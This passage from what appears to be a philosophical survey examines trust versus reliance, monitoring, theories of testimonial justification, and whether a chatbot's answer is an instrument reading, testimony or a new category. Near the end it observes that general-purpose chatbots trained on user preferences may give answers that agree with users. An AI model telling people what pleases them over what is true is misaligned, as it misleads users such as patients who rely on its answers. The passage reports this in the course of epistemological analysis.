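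Kelsall holds that trusting someone means believing that she would keep a commitment if one relied on her to keep it. On this view, what Hawley called trust is "trusting reliance". Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton noticed that ordinary speech supports a distinction of this kind. "I trust you, so you can look after the cat" gives a reason, while "I rely on you, so you can look after the cat" sounds like a mistake.

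*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* suggests a different way to describe Sarah. It defines trusting behaviour as doing one's part in a joint activity while relying on someone else to do theirs. A soldier who surrenders and an enemy who holds his fire are engaged in a joint activity, as are a speaker and a hearer, but Kant and his neighbours were not. The attitude of trust is then a disposition to behave this way, which a person can have even while asleep. Sarah is disposed to leave her cat with Anna but has had no occasion to. If this is right, the cat sitters show only that one can trust a person without currently relying on them, not that trust has nothing to do with reliance.

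Other philosophers have looked for cases in which someone actively trusts but doesn't rely. In one, a friend offers to buy the drinks for a party, not knowing that the host has already bought enough. The host accepts so as not to undermine his confidence. The case is meant to show that she trusts him without relying on him, because she doesn't need the drinks. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* replies that she does rely on him, because she has another goal, for her friend to supply the drinks, and she can't achieve that unless he does.

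Cases of reliance without confidence are a bigger problem for Kelsall's account. Victoria McGeer discusses parents who leave their teenagers with the house or the family car. The parents believe that their children may well abuse their trust, but hope that being trusted will in time make the children more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If this really is trust, then trusting someone doesn't require believing that he will prove trustworthy, and Kelsall's account is wrong. McGeer thinks it is an especially substantial kind of trust, because the parents are willing to rely on their children despite doubting them.

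Kelsall answers that the parents rely in a trusting way but do not yet trust, and supports this with the example of a couple, Sam and Susan, who have agreed to stay together after Susan cheated. Sam refrains from checking up on her although he doubts that she will be faithful. If relying despite doubt is trust at its fullest, then he trusts her most in the first weeks, when his doubts are greatest, and less as they fade. People who have been through this say instead that their trust grew as their doubts faded. Kelsall cites studies of couples after an affair in which the betrayed partners took their urge to check the other's phone or location as a sign of how little they trusted.

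Hieronymi observed that someone in Susan's position could legitimately complain that Sam doesn't fully trust her. J. Adam Carter replied in *Therapeutic trust* (2022) that she could equally well say that Sam must really have trusted her, since he did it without believing in her. Kelsall can account for both reactions. Susan can be grateful that Sam treats her as trustworthy, and hurt that after years of good behaviour he still does not think she is.

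Cogley makes nearly the same distinction between trusting and entrusting. A wife may decide not to check on her unfaithful husband because she believes he has changed, or because constant checking would upset the children. In the second case, she is taking a risk on him. Belief in someone's trustworthiness seems to be part of what most people mean by trusting them.

But the parents' case also shows how little the truster's expectations matter to whether someone has let her down. If the teenagers wreck the house, their parents can fairly say "you let us down", even if they had privately predicted it. Their complaint rests on what they asked of their children and what the children agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that anyone can betray therapeutic trust, but being let down is enough for a complaint. Similarly, the patient who rings the helpline with low expectations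 can complain that the adviser let her down if he makes up an answer.

### Monitoring

If a father trusts his daughter to drive straight home but secretly follows her the whole way, he seems to have stopped trusting her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a similar example with parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car. The insurance reduces what the parents would lose but leaves the teenager as free as before to let them down, whereas following the car takes away some of that freedom. A little checking may be harmless, and nobody has said exactly how much is too much. *Baier's Hume* reports that Baier saw failures of trust both in constant vigilance and in being so afraid of giving offence that one allows no checking.

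Checking an instrument does not spoil its owner's relationship with it. If a thermometer's readings agree with those of a second one, its owner has better grounds for relying on it. He could check it every morning and lose only time. On Nguyen's account, he would trust it less while he kept checking, but he could also test it once, find it accurate and stop thinking about it, as climbers can with a rope.

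Another drawback of checking on people is that they may behave differently when they know someone is watching. A pharmacist who makes no mistakes during a month of inspections may be careful by habit or because of the inspector. The difference may not matter if his employer relies on him only while the inspections continue. But if she wants to stop them, she needs to know how he would behave without them, and his record gives her little evidence of that.

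Whether someone monitors others is also poor evidence of whether she trusts them. Kelsall describes a regulator that supervises organisations it trusts, and Cogley describes a wife who refrains from monitoring her husband for the sake of the children, not because she trusts him. A patient with no training in pharmacology can't check her pharmacist's reasoning, so her failure to check it shows neither trust nor distrust. She can still ask a second pharmacist without distrusting the first.

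### Thermometers, strangers and companies

The accounts disagree most about companies. Baier included firms among the things people can trust. Jones said that only things with wills can be trusted, but she understood this broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Hawley was sceptical. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023), her main reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. Yet a company can make commitments, and a customer who gets the wrong tablets from a pharmacy chain may hold the chain responsible as well as the person behind the counter.

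The table gives the answer that follows from each account's definition, including for cases that its defenders did not discuss.

| Account of trust | Can one trust a thermometer? | A stranger? | A company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low perceived risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encapsulated interest | No | Only if he wants to keep up the relationship | Yes, if it wants to keep its customers |
| Goodwill | No | Yes, if minimal goodwill is enough | Yes, if a firm can have goodwill |
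| Goodwill that the other person owes | No | Usually not | Only if the relationship creates such a debt |
| Participant stance | No | Yes | Only if it is a responsible agent |
| Responsiveness to being counted on | No | Yes, if he would treat it as a reason | Yes, if a firm can treat it as a reason |
| Commitment plus reliance | No | Yes, once he has a commitment, for example by answering a question | Yes by the definition, though Hawley had doubts |
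| Reliance within a joint activity | No | Yes, for example when asking him the time | Only if it can take part in one |
| Unquestioning attitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the other would keep a commitment | No | Yes | Yes |

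## Whether trust gives a reason to believe what one is told

A patient who trusts her pharmacist will usually believe him when he says that two medicines are safe together. She may also have evidence that he is reliable about such things, such as his diploma or his years of good advice to her family. The question is whether her trust, or his assurance, supports her belief in a way that this evidence does not. If it does, she could be justified in believing him on less evidence than she would need to believe a printed table.

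### Positive reasons or a default entitlement

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a hearer needs to be justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists, who follow Hume, think she must have positive reasons to regard his statement as reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. They are called reductionists because they reduce justification by testimony to justification by perception, memory and inference. On their view, she hears him speak, remembers that he or people like him have usually been right, and infers that he is probably right now.

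The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning no belief or doubt that takes away her justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish doubts a hearer has from doubts she ought to have. If she has read that a court fined the pharmacist for inventing test results, she ought to doubt him even if she likes him too much to do so.

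One version of reductionism requires hearers to have evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that hardly anyone has checked enough testimony herself to have such evidence. Most people have never examined a liver or visited an archive, and they usually check what a doctor or historian told them by consulting someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who uses Bill to check on Alice and Carly to check on Bill. Eventually she must rely on someone she has already used, or go on checking forever. The reliability of testimony also varies by subject. People are highly reliable about which music they like and less so about politics, so an average over both would be a poor guide to either.

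Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker, who described the friend with the sunburned nose) defends a more modest version. The hearer needs reasons to think that this speaker is reliable about this subject on this occasion, and she has to watch for signs that he is not. This takes far fewer checks. For example, if a friend often announces that he has a new pet, the hearer can visit and look.

Even so, a three-year-old has checked almost nothing and still seems to learn from her parents. Fricker dealt with this by exempting young children from the requirement. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel is harder to exempt. Defenders of Fricker's approach reply that the traveller knows more than she seems to, for instance that the question is easy and that the stranger gains nothing by misleading her. This is plausible, though she probably learned much of what she knows here from other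 people.

Watching the speaker may also achieve less than Fricker hoped. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who correctly identified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truthful statements. Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements a person hears are honest. If she stops believing everybody and believes only the statements that strike her as honest, judging with the same accuracy, the honest share of what she accepts rises from 95 to about 95.6 per cent, and she rejects 39 per cent of the honest statements. But the judges in such experiments mostly had only the speaker's words and manner to go on, so the results count more against judging honesty by manner than against considering the speaker's incentives, such as whether the pharmacist earns a commission.

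Anti-reductionists, who follow Reid, deny that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe what she is told. Tyler Burge held that a person is entitled to accept anything that others present as true and that she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Anti-reductionists usually compare testimony with memory. A man who remembers eating cereal this morning can justifiably believe that he did without first establishing that his memory is reliable. Coady added that if people's reports were mostly false, nobody could have worked out what their words meant.

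The child and the traveller pose no problem for this view, but it seems to license gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, because he knows nothing about aliens. Burge's principle implies that he may believe it, but Lackey thinks that would be irrational.

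The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Christopher Green compares the finder to someone who suddenly arrives in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window. The apparent window could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away, yet we do not usually require people to rule that out before they believe what they see. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that an anti-reductionist can require hearers to stay alert to signs of untrustworthiness.

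The second reply brings the two views close together, since an alert adult who sees nothing wrong with her pharmacist has already observed a good deal about him. It does not help with the notebook, because the finder has no idea what an unreliable alien would be like. Anti-reductionism therefore seems too permissive for adults in unfamiliar situations, while reductionism requires more first-hand evidence than most people have.

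Trust plays little part in either theory. According to reductionism, a patient treats the pharmacist's statement as evidence. If Burge is right, she may believe any statement she understands, whether or not she trusts the speaker and whether or not he was talking to her.

### The assurance view

Angus Ross, Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that both theories overlook what happens when one person tells another something. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) develops Ross's idea that a speaker offers a reason for belief that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. On this view, called the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something openly takes responsibility for its truth, and this makes her words a reason to believe it.

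*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) has the most detailed account of how trust provides a reason to believe what one is told. On this account, when a pharmacist tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, he intends her to gain access to a reason to believe it simply by recognising this intention. Recognising it makes the reason available to her, but she acquires the reason only if she also trusts him. Telling is thus an invitation to trust, which a hearer can understand and still decline.

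Hinchman supports this with a case in which a hearer declines to trust a speaker. Suppose a man plainly needs to know the time, a woman tells him that it is noon, and he does not treat her words as any reason to believe it. She could fairly feel slighted, unless he had only overheard her telling someone else, or doubted her watch rather than her because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post.

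Speakers sometimes deliberately avoid telling. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother, but he knows that telling her so will start a row, so on the way home he muses aloud that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna may well draw the conclusion, but she cannot demand that he justify it as she could if he had told her. A speaker who says "don't take my word for it" and names a book likewise maintains the claim but withdraws the invitation to trust him.

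These examples show that telling someone something creates a relationship that saying it in front of her does not, but they do not yet show that this relationship gives her a reason to believe it. Assurance theorists argue that evidence supports a belief regardless of what anyone intends, as a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that the person who left it was there, whether or not she meant to leave it. They argue that an assurance gives a reason for belief only because someone meant to give it, and conclude that it is not evidence.

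Arnon Keren answered this argument in 2012, and the argument does look weak. A raised hand at an auction is a bid only if the bidder means it as one, but it is still excellent evidence that he wants the painting. Similarly, a speaker's choice to stake his reputation on a claim can be evidence that the claim is true.

Moran also compares telling with promising, which gives the other person a reason to rely on the promised action. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, finds several differences between them. For example, a half-hearted promise to weed the garden is as binding as an emphatic one, whereas an emphatic assurance is usually a better reason for belief than a hesitant one. We would expect this if an assurance supported belief by revealing how sure the speaker is. Tanesini, in *The gift of testimony*, instead compares telling to offering a gift. This explains why hearers feel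 grateful for information, but even a generous gift can be useless.

Young children are a problem for this theory too. Hinchman's definition requires the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends her to gain a reason to believe by recognising that very intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children usually can't think about other people's thoughts about thoughts until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that.

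### The eavesdropper

If the reason comes from accepting an invitation, only the person invited can have it. Lackey tested this with a case that Schmitt quotes in full. Ben and Kate think they are alone in the office, and Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with Irene, an intern. Earl is eavesdropping. What Ben says is true, and he has excellent grounds for it. Kate and Earl both believe him. They know the same things about his reliability, are equally competent listeners, and have no reason to doubt him.

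The assurance view implies that Kate has a reason that Earl lacks for believing in the affair. But it is hard to see how her belief could be better supported than his. If anything, as Hinchman notes in a footnote, people often find an overheard remark more convincing than one addressed to them.

Ross's and Hinchman's work suggests that Kate and Earl do differ, because Kate could resent Ben if he turned out to be untrustworthy, and he could feel slighted if she doubted him. Lackey doubts that these reactions are limited to Kate's case. Schmitt grants that Kate has a complaint that Earl lacks, but agrees with Lackey that it has no bearing on whether the boss is having an affair. This seems right. If a second customer in the pharmacy overhears the pharmacist's answer and takes the same two medicines, she has as good a reason as the patient to believe that they are safe together, even though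 she would not share the patient's claim on the pharmacist if the answer was careless.

Moran himself replies that Earl also depends on the assurance, since Earl gets a reason only because Ben was telling Kate something. Someone who overhears the words "the rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain" must know what the speaker is doing with them before he can ask whether the speaker is reliable about Spanish weather. Schmitt answers that Earl would need to know what Ben was doing even if Ben's words were ordinary evidence. He adds that listeners who overhear an answer, and later learn that the speaker was taking an oral exam, would not conclude that they had never had a reason to believe it.

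An assurance theorist could also give up the claim that the reason is private. Nickel describes a variant that ties assurance closely to the norms of assertion. If those norms make Ben answerable to anyone who hears him, Earl can have the same reason as Kate, but that reason then no longer depends on a relationship between Ben and Kate.

Lackey's case does not directly test Hinchman's main claim, that a hearer who trusts the speaker can do without evidence about him, because she gives Kate and Earl the same evidence about Ben. A better test would use two travellers who know nothing about a stranger. One asks him the way to a hotel, and the other, who is going to the same hotel, overhears the answer. The assurance view implies that only the first may believe him, but it would be odd for the second to ask somebody else.

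### Lackey's dilemma

Lackey turned the objection into a dilemma. If an assurance can justify a belief whether or not the speaker is reliable, then a pharmacist could justify his patient's belief just by giving her his word, even though he is usually wrong. If the assurance justifies the belief only when the speaker is reliable and the hearer has no defeaters, then the speaker's reliability seems to provide all the justification, and it is unclear what the assurance adds.

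Schmitt's arguments make the first option hard to accept. If someone threatens to hurt the patient unless she stops trusting the pharmacist, she has a strong reason to refuse the pharmacist's invitation, but the threat does not affect her reasons for thinking the medicines safe. The reason that comes from accepting an invitation must therefore be practical. An offer to take responsibility for the truth has the same limitation. A man could toss a coin, announce that the medicines are safe because it landed heads, and sincerely promise to pay for any harm. His offer might make it less costly to act on what he said, but it would give nobody a reason to believe it.

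Most assurance theorists accept the second option. For Moran, an assurance provides some reason to believe, and background conditions such as the speaker's sincerity and care determine whether that reason is a good one. Hinchman holds that trust is not reasonable if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of untrustworthiness that the hearer ought to have. He compares trust in a speaker with trust in one's own memory, which must be reliable, though one needs no evidence that it is.

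This answer is fair up to a point. Striking a match is not pointless just because the match also needs oxygen, and assurance might likewise give a reason to believe only when the speaker is reliable. But the comparison fails because an overhearer's belief still seems well supported without any assurance, whereas a match does not light unless it is struck.

Paul Faulkner's reply is more promising because it connects trust with truth. He starts from the fact that a hearer wants the truth, while a speaker may only want to influence her. On his account, a hearer who trusts a speaker depends on him and expects him to treat her dependence as a reason to tell the truth. If she is right, he will tell the truth as he sees it, so her expectation is relevant to whether she should believe him. Faulkner adds that people brought up with norms of trust and truthfulness come to value them for their own sake,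 which makes such expectations reasonable. Hinchman notes, in discussing Faulkner, that a hearer's intervention can help make an untrustworthy speaker trustworthy.

Suppose the pharmacist is right 90 per cent of the time when he answers casually and 98 per cent of the time when he sees that someone is about to act on his answer. If the patient makes it plain that she is depending on him, she cuts the risk of error from 10 to 2 per cent, so her trust makes his answer more likely to be true.

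But the customer's trust helps by making the speaker more reliable. If he is indifferent to her, her expectation that he will take care does not support her belief, however sincere it is. The second customer in the queue, who hears the same careful answer and knows how he works, has just as good a reason to believe it. Faulkner therefore shows that trust can help bring about the reliability that justifies a belief, but not that trust can replace it.

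Rimoldi and Penelas, in *Testimony and Non-Evidential Reasons for Belief* (2024), use a medical example to defend a stronger role for assurance. Roberto has either a condition that will kill him without a risky operation or a harmless one that needs no treatment. The evidence favours the harmless one, but not strongly enough for him to refuse surgery. His doctor has told him that she keeps the records of seriously ill patients in the left-hand drawer and everyone else's in the right. He sees her take his file from the right-hand drawer and so learns what she believes, but he still cannot decide. Then she gives him her word that he has the harmless condition, and he decides against surgery.

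Rimoldi and Penelas think that Roberto's belief becomes justified only when the speaker gives her word, and that her word is not just more evidence, since he already knew her opinion. They argue that Lackey's objection requires that only evidence can affect whether a belief is justified, whereas they think practical matters can too.

The example does not quite separate the assurance from additional evidence. The drawer shows what the doctor thought when she filed the record, and she might have misfiled it. Her statement is further evidence because it shows that she still thinks so when facing a patient whose life may depend on it. Roberto would get nearly all of this evidence if he overheard her giving the same assurance to the surgeon. Also, even if high stakes raise the amount of evidence a person needs, it does not follow that someone's word can substitute for the missing evidence without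 being evidence itself.

### Trusting because it would be useful

A patient who is tired of worrying would benefit from trusting her pharmacist. This benefit might seem to give her a reason to believe him, since people sometimes decide to trust for the sake of a relationship or their own peace of mind.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that the benefits of trusting someone cannot support full trust. She discusses a drama-class exercise in which one person closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. A participant who is unsure of the group may decide to fall anyway because it will bring them closer. Hieronymi calls this entrusting and distinguishes it from full trust, in which the participant believes that the others will catch her.

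Believing what a person says requires more than merely entrusting something to her. Suppose a woman says she did not make a serious error at work and asks a friend to trust her. He could act as if she were innocent for the sake of the friendship, but that would only give her the benefit of the doubt, and she wants him to believe her. Richard Holton thought the friend could decide to trust her to speak honestly and knowledgeably, and would then believe her. Hieronymi replies that the friend would know his belief came from something unconnected with its truth and, if he were rational, would lose it.

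She concludes that the more a person has to rely on the value of trusting, the less fully she trusts. In her example, a woman and a man agree to have dinner together, and she hears that his friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening. She doubts that he will come but goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and learns of her doubts, he can complain that she did not trust him, even though she turned up.

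If Hieronymi is right, fully trusting a speaker already includes believing that he is telling the truth, and that belief needs its own support. She also observes that someone who treats a friend's word purely as evidence, like the reading of a good thermometer, isn't trusting the friend. She explains the difference with Moran's idea that a trusting hearer accepts the speaker's guarantee and holds the speaker responsible. This may well distinguish trusting belief from other belief, but it does not make a trusting belief more likely to be true.

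### Research teams

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that scientists must depend on one another's character. He returned to large collaborations like the 99-author physics experiment. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements that he cannot check needs the colleague to be truthful, competent and careful, and to know the limits of his own competence. Hardwig concluded that trust is often more basic than data or argument, because a scientist can get most of the data and arguments only by trusting the people who have them.

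Hardwig argued that scientists cannot rely only on their colleagues' self-interest. Although fraud can end a career, replication and peer review catch too little of it for self-interest to keep scientists honest. Better institutions would help, but they too would depend on the honesty of the people who ran them.

This is a serious problem for reductionists who insist on reasons free of testimony. A physicist may have seen a few colleagues withdraw a result after finding a mistake, but she knows most of them only through references, publications and reputation, which are largely testimony. It is much less clear that the example supports the assurance view. A physicist who copies a number from a shared logbook depends on the character of whoever entered it, who may never have told her anything. Her trust is reasonable to the extent that the team is honest and careful, and she usually has some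 indirect evidence that it is.

### What is left for trust to do

All sides agree that a hearer who has good evidence that a speaker is unreliable should not simply take his word. For example, none of them thinks that a patient who knows that her pharmacist stopped reading about new drugs ten years ago should believe him about one because he gives her his word. Reductionists and anti-reductionists both count such evidence as a defeater, Hinchman says that it makes trust unreasonable, and Moran says that an assurance is a good reason only under certain background conditions. They disagree about unreliability that the hearer cannot discover. Those who require justification to be accessible to the believer may say that she is still justified, while reliabilists will say that she is not.

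Telling still changes what the two people owe each other. Hinchman points out that a hearer can require the speaker to give a reason for what he told her, and can complain that he misled her if he has none. If he has also accepted responsibility for the consequences of an error, she can ask him to make up for the harm. Schmitt thinks these practices improve testimony indirectly, because people who expect others to hold them to their word have a motive to find out the truth before they give it. A hearer who knows that a pharmacist would lose his licence for a careless answer has evidence that he is likely to be careful.

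Trust can also permit a person to stop checking. In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Keren argued that someone who trusts another person sees a reason not to take precautions against being let down. This matters to people with limited time, since a patient who looked up every answer her pharmacist gave would save no time by asking him. Hinchman holds that a trusting hearer need not actively assess the speaker, provided that she would notice and respond to signs of untrustworthiness. So if the pharmacist has earned her trust, the patient can stop looking up his answers, but she should start again if he begins to hesitate over the names of new drugs.

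## Whether an AI output is an instrument reading, testimony or neither

The patient asks a chatbot about her two medicines, and it outputs the sentence "The two medicines are safe together." If this output is like a thermometer reading, she needs evidence that the chatbot's outputs match the facts, and if it is wrong, she can say only that the chatbot was faulty. If it is testimony, anti-reductionists would let her believe it without such evidence as long as nothing counted against it, and if it is wrong, she might have a complaint against whoever told her. If it is neither, philosophers need a new account of what would justify her belief and whom she could blame for an error.

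### Reading a result off an instrument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that what justifies scientists in relying on instruments does not justify them in relying on deep learning models. These are programs, including the ones behind chatbots, whose developers adjust millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. His argument challenges the idea that someone who consults a chatbot is reading a result off an instrument, which is natural to think because a chatbot runs on a machine and people use machines to find things out. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, and asks only what justifies them.

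He thinks a good record on tests is not enough. Developers test a model on examples they kept out of its training, but training can yield many models that do equally well on that test and then behave differently in use. In some fields, extreme cases turn up far more often than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test will miss many of them. Someone who understood how a model worked could predict where it would fail, but nobody can tell how it works by inspecting its weights. Philosophers call such a model opaque, meaning that people cannot know the steps that matter to whether its output is justified.

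Users of ordinary instruments have grounds for trusting them besides the test record, and Duede distinguishes two kinds. A Geiger counter is physically mediated. When radiation enters the tube, it frees an electron from the gas inside. An electric field drives that electron into other atoms, which release more electrons, until the current is large enough to detect. If the voltage is high enough, this has to happen, and the user can rely on the counter without knowing why. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

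A computer simulation is theoretically mediated, meaning it carries out a procedure somebody designed from known principles. For example, no exact formula gives the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), so a program approximates it in small steps. Nobody checks every step, but scientists know which equations the program is solving, why the method comes close to the right answer, and when it fails.

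Duede argues that a deep learning model fits neither description. The computer's circuits have to work, but the model is a mathematical function, and someone with enough time could calculate the same outputs by hand. No physical process connects the word "safe" to the two medicines the way ionisation connects a Geiger counter's click to radiation. Nobody designed the model from the principles of pharmacology either. Engineers know the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, but they don't know which general rules, if any, it implements, or when those rules hold.

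The second half of this argument is stronger. Galileo's telescope shows that testing can justify reliance on an instrument nobody understands, and it is not obvious why testing should do less for a fixed mathematical function, which, unlike a telescope, does not wear out. Duede would answer that a lens obeys the same law for the next star as for the last. But a simpler difference may matter more. A thermometer responds mainly to one quantity, so tests at a few temperatures show its owner what to expect in between. A question to a chatbot can vary in wording and subject in countless ways, and nobody knows in advance which variations will affect the answer.

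If so, models and instruments differ in degree. A model that does one narrow job, such as sorting images from a single telescope, may be enough like a thermometer that its users can calibrate it. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, treats such systems as measuring instruments, though unusual ones that learn from data how to arrive at a quantity instead of following a fixed formula.

Freiman has a different objection to the instrument view. Theories of instruments cover whether the gauge is reliable and whether the user can see it properly, but they leave out the content of what the user comes to believe, which matters most when a device produces sentences. This objection seems easier to answer, because testers can work out a chatbot's truth ratio by checking whether its sentences are true, just as they can for a person.

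### Testimony without a speaker

The sentence on the patient's screen looks much more like the pharmacist's answer than like a thermometer reading. Yet most epistemologists deny that a machine can testify. Freiman traces this denial to the common assumptions that a testifier must intend to pass something on, be answerable for its truth, and be someone a hearer could trust. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls automated station announcements "fake testimony". But Freiman and Miller (2020) point out in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that Fricker also accepts that travellers who learn that a machine is announcing the departures still have their reason to believe the announcements.

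Christopher Green concludes that machine testimony is simply testimony. He sees no point in a separate category for sentences that came from a machine if the reader sees the same sentence, uses the same abilities to understand it and has the same experience as when a person wrote it. He may be right about the hearer, but this doesn't settle the dispute about responsibility, which concerns the speaker.

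Sanford Goldberg's objection does concern that side. Suppose Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer reads 38.2 °C. The makers have vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for that reading. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she vouches for that specific claim.

Freiman and Miller reply with the story of a constable on patrol who wants to know how his wife is. A paperboy, a woman hanging out washing and a neighbour pass his question along, and the answer "she's fine" comes back the same way. The messengers vouch only for passing the message on accurately, not for the wife's health, yet the paperboy still gives the constable testimony.

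The story shows that a testifier need not answer for the content of what she says. It gives weaker support for treating a chatbot as a testifier, because the constable's wife is at the far end of the chain and knows how she is. When a chatbot produces a sentence that nobody has written before, there may be no one in her position. Freiman rejects the suggestion that the real speakers are the people who wrote the training text, as a group, because they did not intend to tell the patient anything and because crediting them would distract attention from the engineers and companies that built the system.

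Another proposal is that a machine can testify only if it can be insincere. Bernard Williams thought that a machine that prints a falsehood has merely broken down. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler disagree, and Freiman and Miller give examples. A call centre's recording may tell a caller she is third in the queue because its designers think this will stop her hanging up, and car makers set speedometers to show more than the true speed. In both cases, though, the insincerity seems to be the designers'.

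Freiman and Miller hold that machines can give quasi-testimony. A machine's words qualify if its designers built it to produce words that resemble human testimony closely enough, and if those words conform to a norm like the one that would govern a human speaker in the same setting. An airport announcement qualifies, but an MRI scan does not, because it is not in words. Users can then have quasi-trust in the machine, which rests on what they are entitled to expect of it and not only on its past performance.

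Freiman and Miller gave four reasons for calling machine output "quasi-testimony" rather than testimony, and two are now out of date. They thought machines could not be playful or go beyond their scripts, but today's chatbots do both, and Freiman and Miller said they would have to rethink the notion if that happened. Their third reason, that machines make mistakes people would not, has held up better. For example, one payment system charged a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol. Their fourth reason was that human speakers have moral worth, unlike machines.

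Whether the patient's chatbot meets their definition depends on which norm it was set up to follow. An airport sets up its announcements to give the right departure times, but developers often train general-purpose chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer that agrees with them. The same sentence could therefore be quasi-testimony on a hospital's website, where staff have set up the system to give correct advice, but not from a general-purpose chatbot.

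### New categories

Since neither old category fits well, Freiman proposed a third, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that people get in ordinary language from a non-human source. In 2024 he added the term "AI-testimony". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) defines an output as AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, no human was directly involved in producing it, and people experience it much as they experience human testimony.

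Bell objects to the definition with the case of a student who puts an essay question to several chatbots, picks one of the answers and hands it in. Her professor sees that a chatbot wrote it, but still learns something from it about the Soviet media. This looks like a good example of AI-testimony, but the definition may exclude it because a human chose the text. Bell also objects that the new concept does not help answer the questions that motivated it. If the patient learns that her answer is AI-testimony, she still does not know whether to believe it. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, likewise observes that nobody has given an account of when technology-based beliefs are justified.

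Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs formed from an output by how the user takes it, whatever the source. A user who takes the output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it treats the source as an instrument. People sometimes treat one another as instruments in this sense. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares and concluded that it was time to sell. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophers' term "defeat" into Japanese with the ordinary word for losing. A translator who knows this can put in the right word each time.

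A user who takes a chatbot's answers at face value needs them to be mostly true, or needs to be good at spotting the false ones, while a user who corrects the answers needs only that the errors be consistent, like those of a scale that always reads 2 kg heavy. Chatbots suit the second approach better than people do, because users can test them repeatedly without being rude and share the results with millions of others.

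Iizuka also calculates how far a user's ability to spot errors can make up for an unreliable source. The formula is the same as for a witness's report, except that the user's judgement of the output replaces the report. If 60 per cent of the outputs are true, and the user correctly judges 90 per cent of both the true and the false ones, an output she judges true has about a 93 per cent chance of being true.

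But the patient knows no pharmacology. If she can only guess which answers are wrong, the chance stays at 60 per cent, the chatbot's truth ratio. She also doesn't know of any stable errors that she could correct.

Iizuka's proposal accurately describes what skilled users do, but it cannot determine whom they may blame. Two passengers might ask an airline's chatbot the same question. One takes the answer as the airline's word, and the other treats the chatbot as an instrument that has always been right about fares. If the answer costs them both money, they seem to have the same complaint against the airline.

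### Reasoning as if the system testified

Bell instead proposes keeping the concepts as they are and using a human testifier as a model of the AI system, much as chemists use wooden balls and sticks as a model of a molecule. He recommends doing this unless the system obviously differs from a person in a way that bears on the question. He borrows his conditions for a good analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The model and the thing it models must share observable features, those features must produce the property of interest in the model, and no known difference between the two may prevent the features from producing it in the thing modelled.

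Suppose the patient gets conflicting answers from two chatbots. A novice choosing between human experts can consider their track records, what other experts think and where their interests lie, because all of these bear on who is likely to be right. Bell thinks the patient can choose between the chatbots in much the same way, because even if they lack beliefs and sincerity, this does not affect the comparison.

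Track records do seem to carry over. Agreement is trickier, because developers train many systems on much the same text. If a third chatbot agrees with the first, their answers may be no more independent than those of two pharmacists who consult the same misprinted table. Exam results carry over less well. A person who passes a pharmacy exam can nearly always read a label correctly, but the $81 billion petrol bill suggests that a machine can fail in ways a person would not. Bell's conditions allow for such differences only after somebody has discovered them, so the method is riskiest with new systems.

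The method does not help with questions of blame. Bell lists being a proper target of resentment among the human features that AI systems lack, and that difference bears on whether the patient could resent a chatbot's answer.

### The comparison with experts

Some philosophers compare AI systems with experts. A layman can follow neither a specialist's reasoning nor a chatbot's computations, so if he may defer to the specialist, perhaps he may also defer to the chatbot. Boisseau (2026) rejects this argument in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, denying that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts just because both are opaque to some degree.

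Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

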